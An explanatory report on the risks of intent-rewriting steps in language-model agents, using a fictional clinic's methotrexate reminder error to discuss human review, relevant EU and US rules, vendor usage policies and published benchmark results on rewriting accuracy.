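# Human oversight of language-model agents in high-stakes settings and the risk of relying on intent rewriting

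## What an intent rewriter does and the warning attached to it

A conversational agent is a program that takes requests in ordinary language and carries them out with other software, for example by booking a flight, drafting an email or adding a calendar entry. Most such agents now run on large language models. In the simplest design, the model that decides what to do receives the whole conversation. Some developers first have another language model, called an *intent rewriter*, turn the conversation into a short statement of what the user wants. The rest of the system works from this statement, called the *rewrite*. The messages as the user and the agent wrote them are called the *raw conversation*.

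The rewrite gives the rest of the system a clearer instruction, but it also makes every later step depend on a sentence that the user did not write and may never see. This matters little in a restaurant search but a good deal in a *high-stakes setting*, where an error can cause serious or irreversible harm to someone's health, safety, money, liberty or rights. The usual advice for such settings is *human oversight*, which covers all the ways people monitor, check, correct or stop an automated system. *Human review* is the part of oversight in which a person examines a particular case, before or after the agent acts.

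### One request from start to finish

Mitra, Zhang and colleagues at Megagon Labs described an agent with a rewriting step in *RECAP* (2025) and built a benchmark to find out which rewrites lead to better plans. They revised the paper in January 2026, and *RECAP* (2026) appeared that March in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference. Their system has a chat agent that talks with the user but does not do the task. A *planner* turns the request into steps, and action agents carry them out, for instance by searching the web or creating a file. The intent rewriter sits between the chat agent and the planner.

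A fictional clinic has put such an assistant on its website. The clinic is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the agent to use, as distinct from the company that developed the model. A patient who takes methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis asks the assistant for reminders. The chat agent asks, "Daily at 8?" The patient answers, "8 is fine. Mondays, as always." This accepts the hour but casually corrects the frequency from daily to weekly.

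The intent rewriter receives the exchange and produces one line, "Set a daily 8:00 methotrexate reminder." The planner receives only that line. In RECAP, the planner outputs a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of steps with arrows showing which step needs the result of which, and with no loops. For this request, the graph would have two steps, creating a reminder that repeats every day at 8:00 and then reporting back. The reminder service accepts the entry because a daily alarm is an ordinary request. The chat agent then tells the patient, "Your 8:00 methotrexate reminder is set," which is true but doesn't say how often the reminder repeats.

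The clinic is fictional, but real patients have made this dosing error. People who take methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis, psoriasis or Crohn's disease take it once a week, and taking it daily can kill them. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) knew of 11 UK reports of serious toxicity from accidental daily dosing between January 2006 and July 2020 (*Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases*, 2020). Some reported overdoses were fatal, with sepsis, kidney failure or aplastic anaemia (in which the bone marrow makes too few blood cells). The European Medicines Agency's review, described in *New measures to avoid potentially fatal dosing errors with methotrexate*, found that mistakes in dosing frequency can happen at any step from prescribing the medicine to taking it. An assistant that sets reminders adds another step where the frequency can be wrong.

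People also make this mistake without software. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *GPhC writes to pharmacy teams after methotrexate dispensed* reported that the British pharmacy regulator wrote to pharmacy teams after methotrexate was dispensed with an instruction to take it once daily. Pharmacy Times' *Implement strategies now to prevent patient death from accidental daily methotrexate dosing* advises prescribers to avoid specifying Monday where they can, because someone may misread it as "morning". A simple check for the word "daily" would also flag some correct prescriptions, since, as MHRA notes, some cancer regimens require daily methotrexate.

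A daily reminder may not lead to a daily dose, because a patient who has taken the medicine every Monday for years may ignore Tuesday's alarm. A newly diagnosed patient, or a carer who has just taken over, might follow it. The frequency in this request is a *critical field*, meaning a detail whose change alters the harm an action can do. Other critical fields include doses, recipients, amounts and the word "not".

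### Why developers rewrite at all

Mitra and colleagues argue that giving the planner the raw conversation instead also goes wrong, and they name four difficulties. The user's intent may be *underspecified*, as when someone needs to cook for a party and wants the food to be easy to eat, but does not know how many guests are coming. The conversation may be *noisy*, with greetings and digressions around the request. The intent may have *shifted*, so that an early message describes something the user no longer wants. Or there may be *multiple* intents, with no clear line between them.

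Two of their examples show how a planner handles such material. In one, a user asks for an Italian restaurant, the chat agent asks whether they would like pasta or pizza, and the user decides on Mexican food instead. Working from the raw conversation, the planner searches for pizza and pasta, treating the agent's suggestions as the user's requests. In the other, a user wants to book a flight to Seattle and get information about hotels there, but the planner books both the flight and a hotel.

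There is independent evidence that models handle conversations badly. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions from existing benchmarks into fragments and had a simulated user reveal them over several turns. Models averaged 90% when they received the whole instruction at once and 65% when it arrived in pieces. Once they went wrong, they tended not to recover. Those models are now old, but a newer one had the same problem. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured GPT-5.2 at above 90% on complete instructions and 48.5% on fragmented ones, over four kinds of task.

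Liu and colleagues think the main problem is interpretation. They say a user's fragmentary reply often adds to or corrects what came before, but the model takes it as confirmation. Something close to this happens in the clinic, where "8 is fine" sounds like a yes and so seems to confirm the agent's own word "daily" as well. They propose an intent rewriter, called a Mediator, guided by rules that another model derives from pairs of failed and successful interactions. One such rule is that a user who has not explicitly approved a solution is not satisfied with it.

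Adding a rewriter does not necessarily remove the agent's influence, because the rewriter can misread the user in the same way. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego and Microsoft Research tested this in *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026). Their system normally extracts a statement of the task from the user's messages alone. When the extracting model also saw the assistant's messages, accuracy fell from 80% to 40% on mathematics problems and from 53% to 11% on programming problems, below the 60% and 16% the assistant scored without intervention. Telling the extractor to rely only on what the user had stated did not close the gap. The drops are large, but their exact sizes deserve little weight because they come from single runs on problems chosen for their difficulty.

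Hiding the agent's messages would have helped the methotrexate patient, whose own words contain both the hour and the weekday. It would not help a patient who answered "yes" to "Mondays at 8?", because only the agent's message contains the day and time. The same researchers found this problem with a simulated telephone-support agent that looks up information during the conversation. Deleting the assistant's messages also deleted its lookup results, and the success rate fell to 0% on every model. Their more careful methods avoided this collapse, but none did better than keeping the full conversation. A clinic assistant that consults patient records is more like that agent than like a model solving a mathematics puzzle, so the case for rewriting is weaker there than the headline results suggest.

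Rewriting has nonetheless reached products. OpenAI's *Deep research* documentation describes how ChatGPT's deep research feature uses an intermediate model to ask the user clarifying questions and combine the answers with the original request into a more detailed prompt for the research model. This rewriter expands the request where RECAP's condenses it, but both pass the rewritten version to another model. The consequences are milder in deep research because the research model mostly searches and reads. When developers connect data sources to their own version, OpenAI requires them to turn off human approval for those sources, on the ground that search and retrieval change nothing. That reason does not apply to actions that do change something, such as setting a medication reminder.

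### Three techniques that look similar

Intent rewriting is most similar to plain summarisation. Mitra and colleagues print the prompts for both. For the plain summary, they just ask the model to summarise the conversation. For the rewrite, they ask for a single, concise sentence in the style of an instruction that captures the user's latest intent and leaves out noise. For a user who starts with a birthday cake and switches to cookies, the plain summary still mentions the cake, while the intent rewriter returns an instruction to prepare a batch of fresh chocolate chip cookies.

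Liu and colleagues found that, with GPT-4o-mini, plain summaries barely improved performance over the raw conversation (54.7% against 53.6%), whereas their intent rewriter raised it to 73.9%. A faithful summary preserves the agent's mistakes. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* reports that a model told to condense conversations faithfully flagged an assistant error in none of 340 summaries.

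But faithfulness is useful when a person will read the result. A plain summary of the methotrexate exchange would probably mention both "daily" and "Mondays", and a nurse might notice the conflict. An intent rewriter has to choose between them, and its output doesn't show that it made a choice. RECAP prompts the model for "only the necessary specifications" and allows necessary assumptions, so the model has to decide whether a weekday is necessary.

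Search-query rewriting is older and has a narrower purpose, which is to make one question usable by a search engine. If someone asks about throat cancer and then "Is it treatable?", the query rewriter replaces "it" with "throat cancer". Galimzhanova, Muntean and colleagues (2024), in *Rewriting Conversational Utterances with Instructed Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT for this and improved retrieval. In their own example, however, the user moves on with "Tell me about lung cancer", which needs no rewriting, and the model changes it to a request about throat cancer. It then carries the wrong disease into the next question, about symptoms. A person who gets pages about throat cancer can notice the mistake and search again.

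Newer query rewriters can also use search results. In *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search* (2026), the system issues a rewrite, receives the passages it retrieves and can then rephrase. An intent rewriter like RECAP's gets no such feedback, because it writes only once, before the plan is made.

The traditional method is to classify messages into fixed intents. The developer lists the things users may want, each with slots to fill, and the software assigns every message to an entry on the list. Mitra and colleagues object that such lists break down in open-ended conversation because they force requests into categories that do not match the user's goal. That objection is fair for a general assistant, but a fixed list has some advantage for a clinic that offers perhaps a dozen services. For example, a reminder form with a required frequency slot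 gives ordinary software a definite value to compare with the prescription, although a model can still fill the slot wrongly.

Developers can also keep a structured record without discarding the conversation. *Intent-Driven Situation Tracking for User-Centric Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) proposes a running record of the user's intents, the details still missing, the constraints and the progress made. The agent receives this record along with the recent turns of the dialogue. In the clinic, the component that chooses the action would then still receive the words "Mondays, as always".

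### The warning in RECAP

RECAP closes with an ethics statement, and its last sentence cautions against "over-reliance on such systems without human oversight", above all where the stakes are high or safety depends on the result. *Over-reliance* means accepting a system's output more often than its accuracy warrants. (Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other available information shows it to be wrong, is one way people come to do it.)

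The warning is limited to that one sentence. The rest of the statement covers synthetic data, annotator consent and the models' terms of use. Mitra and colleagues call for oversight but do not specify which requests a person should see, whether the check comes before or after the action, or whether the reviewer should see the raw conversation or only the rewrite. The warning is also easy to miss. Megagon Labs' *The Missing Layer in Agentic AI Planning*, a post that presents the work to developers, acknowledges that planning and execution "inherit the error" when the planner gets an unclear or outdated statement of intent, but it recommends better rewriting and does not mention human oversight.

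The warning is also not based on observed harm. Language models wrote the benchmark's 810 conversations, 162 of which are about health, and people then vetted them. In the main experiments, the planner turned a rewrite into a plan without contacting a user or any outside system, and people or a model judged which of two plans served the user better. People preferred plans from the intent rewriter more often than those from the raw conversation or a plain summary, but nobody carried out a plan. The experiments therefore cannot show how often a bad rewrite leads to a bad action, or whether a reviewer would catch it in time.

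Each annotator also saw the original conversation next to the two plans, so anyone who read "Mondays, as always" could have marked down a plan with a daily reminder. The clinic's planner receives only the rewrite, and no person compares its plan with the patient's words unless the clinic arranges it.

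## Why human review is advised, and where it is required

Comparing the plan with the patient's words would take a nurse's time, so the clinic needs to know what benefit to expect. People who advise human review usually rely on some mix of four claims: developers cannot test everything an agent might do, some of its actions are irreversible, people know things that the system does not, and someone has to answer for the result. Each claim is partly right, but they support different kinds of review, and sometimes a less demanding measure than review.

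### The argument for review

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that someone has to judge an agent's actions while it is running, because testing beforehand is limited. Developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance, and testing multi-step behaviour costs far more than testing single answers.

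The number of sequences does grow quickly. A planner with 12 available actions has 248,832 possible five-step sequences (12⁵). The clinic's reminder takes only two steps, so a tester could try all 144 sequences. Those tests would not catch the mistake, because creating a reminder and reporting back is the right plan for this patient and only the frequency is wrong. The clinic can never test everything patients might write. The claim therefore holds even for a small agent, but it only shows that something must check requests as they arrive. Ordinary software could compare the frequency with the prescription, without the risk of fatigue. The clinic needs a person to catch the mistakes that such software cannot recognise.

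The argument from irreversible actions is clearest for agents that operate real software. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that with such agents, a mistake that would often have remained text in a dialogue can become a deleted file, a leaked secret or an unintended transfer. But a designer has to judge reversibility by the effects on people as well as on the software. Clinic staff can delete a mistaken medication reminder in seconds, but they cannot undo the week of tablets a patient took because of it. A designer who looked only at the reminder service would call the action reversible and allow it without human review.

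This argument also affects timing, since a check after the first few doses is of little use. The safeguard does not always have to be a person. Chen and colleagues list permission limits and rollback alongside human escalation, and the clinic could withhold the assistant's permission to create reminders for a short list of dangerous medicines.

For intent rewriting, the best reason for review is probably that people have information the system lacks. The methotrexate patient knows which day the tablets are for. The chat agent had this fact too, because the patient typed it, but the planner did not. A clinic, however, would employ a nurse as the reviewer. A nurse can look up the prescription and knows that daily methotrexate is dangerous for someone with arthritis, but cannot tell whether a patient who asks for a reminder about "the blue one" means the inhaler or the tablet. A newly diagnosed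 patient may not know the schedule at all, and might confirm a daily reminder without hesitation. The clinic should therefore ask whoever has the missing fact, sometimes the user and sometimes a clinician.

The last claim, that somebody must answer for the decision, is weaker than it sounds, because the clinic is answerable to its patients whether or not a nurse approved the reminder. Naming a reviewer helps only if that person had the information to spot the mistake and the power to stop it. Mitchell and colleagues complain that oversight now falls almost entirely on users, while the mechanisms they would need to do it well are "virtually absent". Without those mechanisms, a reviewer's approval mostly determines who is blamed for a mistake.

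### What review costs

Suppose the assistant handles 300 requests a day and a nurse needs one minute to read each conversation and check it against the patient's record. Reviewing every request would take five hours of nursing time a day, most of it spent on requests with nothing wrong. Waiting for review can also do harm. If a patient asks on Sunday night for a reminder at 8:00 on Monday and the nurse starts work at 9:00, the reminder won't be approved in time and the patient may miss the dose.

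Review can also make decisions worse. A developer who knows that a nurse will check everything may accept a worse rewriter, and the nurse may come to trust it. In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing automation wears down the skills it depends on, partly through *approval fatigue*, the decline in attention when someone is asked to approve too many actions. They want developers and deployers to support overseers better rather than do without them.

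Together, these costs make it hard to justify reviewing everything. Review is well justified where a mistake would be serious, nobody could reverse it in time, and ordinary software would not catch it. There is little reason to review most of what a clinic assistant does, such as telling people when the car park closes.

### What counts as high stakes

A system's purpose is a bad guide to how much harm it could cause. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate this with household gas appliances. A system that makes combustion more efficient is meant to save energy, but the Commission would count it as a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide, a fire or an explosion. It would not count a system that adjusts the heating to a family's habits if failure only left the house cold or raised the bill.

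A deployer can examine an agent's requests in the same way, by supposing that the rewriter gets each critical field wrong in turn and following the consequences until they reach a person. A request is high-stakes if the error could plausibly cause serious harm to someone's health, safety, money, liberty or rights before anyone noticed and corrected it. By this test, a request that sets how often a patient takes methotrexate or who receives an HIV result is high-stakes, but one that only sets the hour of a flu jab is not.

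The word "plausibly" excludes far-fetched links, such as one between a misbooked appointment and a death. The European Commission likewise requires more than a theoretical possibility of failure. A methotrexate dosing error easily meets that condition, because accidental daily dosing has already poisoned patients.

Unlike the Commission's test for whether a component endangers people or property, this test covers purely financial loss. An agent that sends someone's pension to the wrong account is high-stakes in any ordinary sense. This test also classifies kinds of request, while the law classifies whole systems, so a deployer can easily run a high-stakes request through a system that the law does not treat as high-risk.

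### Finding out which rules apply

The clinic can sort the rules it finds by who could enforce them. Regulators and courts enforce legislation. A model supplier enforces its own usage policy, usually by cutting off the customer, and a patient harmed by a breach has no obvious way to rely on that policy. Nobody enforces advice, although a court might consider it when deciding whether a clinic took reasonable care. RECAP's warning against over-reliance and the Commission's guidelines are both advice. The May 2026 version of the guidelines is still a draft, and even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

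The clinic then needs to establish where its patients are, what it tells people the assistant is for, whose model it uses, and whether it bought or built the assistant, because each of these can change the answer.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act's main oversight duties are in two articles, and both concern only high-risk systems. Article 14 sets out what the *provider* must build. The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system to:

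- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch its operation for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output, in a particular case
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop

The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Either way, the measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

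Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires less than many people take "human in the loop" to mean. It requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must each verify the match, with exceptions for some police and border work. For other high-risk systems, a provider could apparently comply without anyone approving ordinary cases in advance, as long as overseers could see what the system was doing and step in.

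The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system may present a risk, as Article 79 of the Act defines it, even when they use it as instructed, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities and suspend its use. They must also report any serious incident immediately. Where they control the input data, they must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative. When a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses makes or helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must also inform those people.

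For the clinic, "authority" would mean that the nurse can cancel a reminder without asking a manager, and "support" would surely include enough time to read. The requirement to follow the provider's instructions also gives those instructions legal force. If they require a pharmacist to approve medicine schedules, a clinic that skips this step breaches Article 26 as well as the provider's recommendations.

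Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the starting date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products and their safety components. According to the National Law Review, the amending regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026. Parliament and Council did not change the wording of Article 14 or Article 26, but several amendments around them affect deployers:

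- **Older systems.** The high-risk duties will cover a system that is already in use on the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private clinic that launches now and leaves the design alone might never come under Article 26. It is unclear whether replacing the intent rewriter would count as a significant change.
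- **Regulated products.** By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where product legislation already gives equivalent protection, and it can then limit some of the Act's requirements for those products. Article 14 is among the articles it can limit, but Article 26 is not.
- **Staff knowledge.** Article 4 already applies to every deployer, whatever the system's class. It now requires measures to support the AI literacy of staff, without a guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

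### Which systems are high-risk

A system can count as high-risk if it is a product, or a product's safety component, and EU product legislation covers that product and requires a third party to assess it. A system can also count as high-risk if Annex III lists its use. The annex covers areas such as employment, education, essential services and law enforcement.

For both routes, the European Commission looks first at the purpose the provider gives in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. If a provider presents a system as suitable for nearly anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service will not change this if the sales material promotes them.

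Adding a nurse won't take a system out of the high-risk class either. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of the draft guidelines, explains that human involvement does not change what a system is for, and that oversight is a duty that follows from high-risk status. The Commission would also assess linked systems as one system when their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, and would do the same for agents that coordinate actions for a high-risk purpose. A developer therefore could not present the intent rewriter as a harmless text tool and the planner as a separate product.

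The clinic may also have a provider's obligations. A deployer takes these on if it changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that the system becomes high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that creates an agent to sift CVs. A clinic that built its own triage agent from a general model could be in the same position, and would have to meet Article 14 as well as Article 26. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendments, the original provider must then supply documentation, details of known failure modes and access for testing, unless it clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, so the clinic should look for such a statement before it starts building.

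### Other laws, contracts and advice

The AI Act leaves the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, almost entirely unchanged. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The Commission proposed rewording the article in November 2025, so a deployer should check the text in force.

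Some American states have passed laws covering narrower groups. In August 2025 Illinois barred licensed therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic communication with clients. Therapists must review and approve any treatment plan that AI generates, but they may use AI for administrative support such as appointment reminders. Under California's SB 1120, in effect since January 2025, health insurers may not let software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another competent licensed professional may decide that care is not medically necessary.

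Contract terms can go further than either statute. OpenAI's usage policies of 29 October 2025 prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including medicine and insurance, without human review. Anthropic's policy of 15 September 2025 covers consumer-facing uses in fields such as healthcare. It requires a qualified professional to review advice, recommendations or decisions that directly affect individuals before they become final, and it requires the customer to disclose the use of AI. Both companies revise these policies, so later versions may differ.

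Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, addresses agents more directly than any other government framework. It advises organisations to set checkpoints where a person must approve an action, especially a high-stakes or irreversible one. These checkpoints are closer to what most people picture as human review than anything in Article 14, but the framework is voluntary.

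| Source | Who is bound | What is required | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Measures to support staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025; current wording since 27 July 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | A design that lets people understand, monitor, override and stop the system | 2 December 2027 (Annex III uses); 2 August 2028 (products) |
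| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Competent overseers with authority and support; monitoring; logs | Same dates as Article 14 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | Limits on solely automated significant decisions; human intervention under some exceptions | 25 May 2018 |
| Illinois therapy law | Licensed therapists, and anyone offering therapy | Professional approval of AI-generated treatment plans; no therapy by AI | August 2025 |
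| California SB 1120 | Health plans and health insurers | A licensed professional decides medical necessity | 1 January 2025 |
| OpenAI usage policies | Customers, by contract | Human review of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas | Version of 29 October 2025 |
| Anthropic usage policy | Customers, by contract | Professional review and disclosure in high-risk consumer uses | Version of 15 September 2025 |
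| Singapore framework for agents | Nobody (voluntary) | Human approval at significant checkpoints | January 2026 |

### Where the clinic assistant falls

If the clinic is private and in an EU country, the nearest use in Annex III is emergency triage. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, reports that the Commission's draft expressly treats systems that prioritise emergency department patients as high-risk, and that chatbots that assess the urgency of mental health crises could also be in scope. The draft excludes tools for managing medical appointments, and a reminder service looks much more like one of those than like triage.

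This could change as the clinic adds features. Fever can be a sign of methotrexate toxicity, so the clinic might naturally want the assistant to ask about it and tell some patients to come in that day. The assistant would then be sorting patients by urgency. It is uncertain whether a rheumatology clinic's symptom checker is close enough to emergency triage, so the clinic should get advice before adding this feature.

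The product route depends on medical device law. An alarm that rings at a time the patient chose is probably not a medical device, while software that works out a dosing schedule from a prescription is closer to being one. If the assistant is a medical device that needs a third-party assessment, it is high-risk from August 2028. The assistant could also be a safety component of another regulated product, such as a connected pill dispenser. Parliament and Council now exclude systems used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience or user assistance, unless their failure would endanger health. A wrong dosing frequency in a pill dispenser would be such a failure.

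So the assistant in its present form is probably outside the high-risk class, even though one of its mistakes could kill someone. The other rules add little. Setting a reminder is unlikely to be a "decision" under Article 22 of the GDPR, though refusing someone an appointment might be. The Illinois and California laws would not cover this request even if the clinic moved there, because the request involves neither therapy nor insurance. The model supplier's terms may come closest to requiring review now, but it is debatable whether a reminder that the patient asked for is medical advice or a high-stakes decision, so the clinic would do well to get the supplier's answer in writing. The clinic's best reason for having a nurse check methotrexate reminders is the harm a mistake could cause.

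### Whether any rule covers the rewrite

None of these laws or usage policies mentions an intermediate rewrite. Article 14 refers mostly to a system's "output". A developer could reasonably argue that the reminder is the output and the rewrite is an internal step. On this reading, the nurse must be able to cancel the daily reminder but has no right to see the message containing "Mondays".

The Act can also be read more strictly, because overseers must be able to monitor the system's operation and detect anomalies, and nobody can detect that the rewriter dropped a word without seeing both the original and the rewritten text. This reading seems better for a system whose rewriter and planner the Commission would assess together, but it is untested. The Act provides for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, which could settle this.

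The deployer's duties leave a similar gap. If the rewriter and the planner are one system, that system's input is what the patient typed, so the rule on relevant input data does not apply to the rewritten sentence passed to the planner. The six-month rule covers the logs the system generates automatically, so it helps an investigator only if the developer chose to log the rewrite.

In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit score, though an intermediate result, can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender draws strongly on it. The clinic's planner depends on the rewrite at least as heavily, but the analogy is loose because a score evaluates a person, while a rewrite only records what the person asked for. California's SB 1120 requires an insurer's software to base its determination on the patient's clinical history and on the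 circumstances as the requesting provider presented them. An insurer that fed its software a faulty summary of the doctor's request could have trouble showing that it met this requirement.

A contract can close the gap sooner. For high-risk systems, the European Parliament and Council require the provider and its suppliers to specify in writing the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply, with an exemption for many open-source components. A clinic outside the high-risk class can ask for a similar written agreement when it buys the assistant. It needs a clause requiring the log to contain the raw conversation, the rewrite and the action taken for every request.

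## What rewriting improves and what it gets wrong

Such a log would show the clinic how often its own rewriter goes wrong, but there is no log before launch, so the clinic has to rely on other people's tests. Rewriting improved results in most published tests, sometimes by a lot. Many mistakes remained in all of them, though, and nobody counted how many could have hurt someone.

### Which plans people preferred

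Mitra and colleagues ran the test closest to the clinic's case, because their rewriter feeds a planner. Human annotation is expensive, so they used only 150 of their 810 synthetic conversations, spread evenly over topics, lengths and types of difficulty. For each conversation, the planner made one plan from the raw text, one from a plain summary and one from the rewrite. Three annotators compared the plans two at a time, without knowing which input had produced each one, and a majority vote decided each comparison.

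The intent rewriter won 31.9% of its comparisons, tied 59.5% and lost 8.6%. Excluding ties, it won about 79%. The overall percentages fit 67 wins, 125 ties and 18 losses, or two comparisons for each of 105 conversations. The other 45 conversations were for a later test.

The intent rewriter did best when the user changed their mind, winning half of those comparisons and losing fewer than 5%. In the same situation, the plain summary won only 2.4% of its comparisons and lost 50%. When the user had made a clear request from the start, the intent rewriter won only 20.5% and lost 11.4%.

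In these figures, a tie could mean that two plans were equally good or equally bad. If the raw conversation and the rewrite had both led to a daily methotrexate reminder, the annotators would have recorded a tie. A loss could be trivial, since the annotators also judged how detailed the steps were and whether they came in a sensible order. A plan could lose a comparison because of an unnecessary step or a wrong weekday, and either would count as one loss.

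RECAP also includes what Mitra and colleagues call "fake" intent shifts, in which the user seems to start a new request but is adding to the old one. In their example, a user wants to learn Python and JavaScript. The agent asks what for, and the user answers, "I want to build mobile and web apps." A rewriter that detects intent shifts too readily returns "Build mobile and web apps", and the planner starts developing an app instead of planning lessons.

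On underspecified requests, the plain summary won 20% of its comparisons and the intent rewriter won 17.5%. The paper attributes the rewriter's weaker result to fake shifts, where the rewriter finds changes in the user's intent that aren't there. But the difference is one comparison in 40, and the plain summary also lost one more, so the numbers are hardly evidence that either method is better. The example of a fake shift is still worth taking seriously, because the rewriting prompt warns the model that the user's intent may have changed completely, which could easily lead it to find changes that didn't happen.

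Mitra and colleagues then trained a rewriter on the annotators' choices. When annotators preferred one plan to another, the rewrite behind the preferred plan became a positive example and the other rewrite a negative one. On 45 held-out conversations, the trained rewriter beat the untrained one in 48.9% of comparisons, tied in 28.9% and lost in 22.2%. A second version, trained on another model's preferences, lost more often than it won.

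I would not put much weight on the improvement from training on human preferences. When an automated judge compared the same two rewriters on the full benchmark, the trained one won 26.8% of comparisons and lost 28.7%. That judge agreed with people only about 65% of the time, so its result doesn't refute the human evaluation, but the human evaluation's 45 conversations are too few to settle which rewriter is better. The training also rewards any rewrite that leads to a plan people like. An annotator who likes a well-ordered plan and overlooks the missing "Mondays" would teach the rewriter to drop weekdays.

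The gain from rewriting depends on how difficult the conversations are, and Mitra and colleagues generated most of theirs to be hard. They also tested 70 conversations adapted from IN3, a benchmark of vague requests, and about two-thirds of the comparisons between the intent rewriter and the raw conversation were ties. A clinic whose patients mostly send simple requests like "Move my appointment to Friday" should expect a smaller benefit than RECAP's main results suggest.

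### Whether a rewrite keeps the user's meaning

Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, tested rewriting on real prompts, which are messier than synthetic ones. They used WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with a chatbot. They looked for messages in which the user sounded dissatisfied and had a model rewrite the user's previous prompt, using the conversation so far as context. A chatbot answered the rewritten prompt, and GPT-4o judged whether this answer was better than the original one.

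With GPT-4o as both rewriter and chatbot, the new answer beat the original 79.6% of the time and lost 19.1%. Some of that gain probably came from the chatbot. When the small model Llama 3 8B rewrote the prompts, the new answers won 36.5% of the time if Llama also wrote the answers and 58.9% if GPT-4o did. The sample also favours rewriting, because every prompt in it had already led to an answer that disappointed someone.

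A smaller check by people is more useful for the clinic. Five members of the research team rated how well 100 rewrites kept the user's intent, with at least two people rating each one. They rated 74% as keeping it strongly, 21% as keeping it somewhat and 5% lower. The raters were judging their own system and knew which version was the rewrite.

A rating of overall meaning gives no special weight to a critical field, so the 95% figure is not a measure of safety. If a user asks for a weekly methotrexate reminder and the rewrite is "Set a daily 8:00 methotrexate reminder", it still keeps the medicine, the hour and the wish for a reminder. A reasonable rater could well say that it keeps the intent somewhat, even though the frequency is wrong.

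Sarkar and colleagues also had the rewriter list its assumptions. Raters found assumptions in 74 of the 100 cases and called them "very" plausible in 65% of those. Plausibility had no clear relation to whether the rewrite led to a better answer. A nurse who reads rewrites and stops only the odd-looking ones could therefore miss a wrong assumption, such as that a medicine reminder should be daily, which is plausible for most medicines but wrong for some.

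Rewrites worked a little better later in a conversation, when the model had more context. GPT-4o's rewrites won 83.0% of the time in conversations of five turns or more and 78.3% in shorter ones. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that early in a conversation, a model should ask a follow-up question instead of guessing.

Whether a rewrite keeps the intent also seems to depend on the kind of change. Among the software prompts, most of the rewrites that kept the intent had only tidied the structure or shortened the wording. Those that scored poorly had often tried to make the prompt more specific or to state its goal more clearly. The finding rests on small numbers, but it is a concern for agents because a planner needs a specific goal.

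Most of the poorly rated rewrites came from requests for writing with explicit or otherwise inappropriate content. The rewriter made these requests more acceptable, which often completely changed what the user was asking for. In other failed cases, the rewriter carried out the prompt instead of rewriting it. For example, when a prompt began with "modify:", it modified the text. In a system like the clinic's, the planner would then receive finished text instead of an instruction.

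### How much accuracy a rewriter recovers

Tasks with checkable answers can be scored without relying on raters' opinions. Liu and colleagues used programming, database queries, function calls and mathematics. Their rewriter raised GPT-5.2's average score on fragmented conversations from 48.5% to 72.6%. They report an average of 92.7% for complete instructions, although the four scores they list average 91.05%. By either figure, the rewriter recovered a little over half of the points lost to fragmentation.

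The gain was largest on function calls, the tasks most like setting a reminder, where the score rose from 35.6% to 76.2%. On database queries, it rose from 49.4% to 64.5%, still far below the 96.3% that GPT-5.2 scored with complete instructions.

Liu and colleagues ran every task five times. With the rewriter, GPT-5.2 got the same result on all five runs for 63.5% of tasks, up from 46.8% without it. On the other tasks, more than a third of the total, it was right at least once and wrong at least once. A clinic that tries the methotrexate exchange once and sees a weekly reminder still knows little about what will happen next time.

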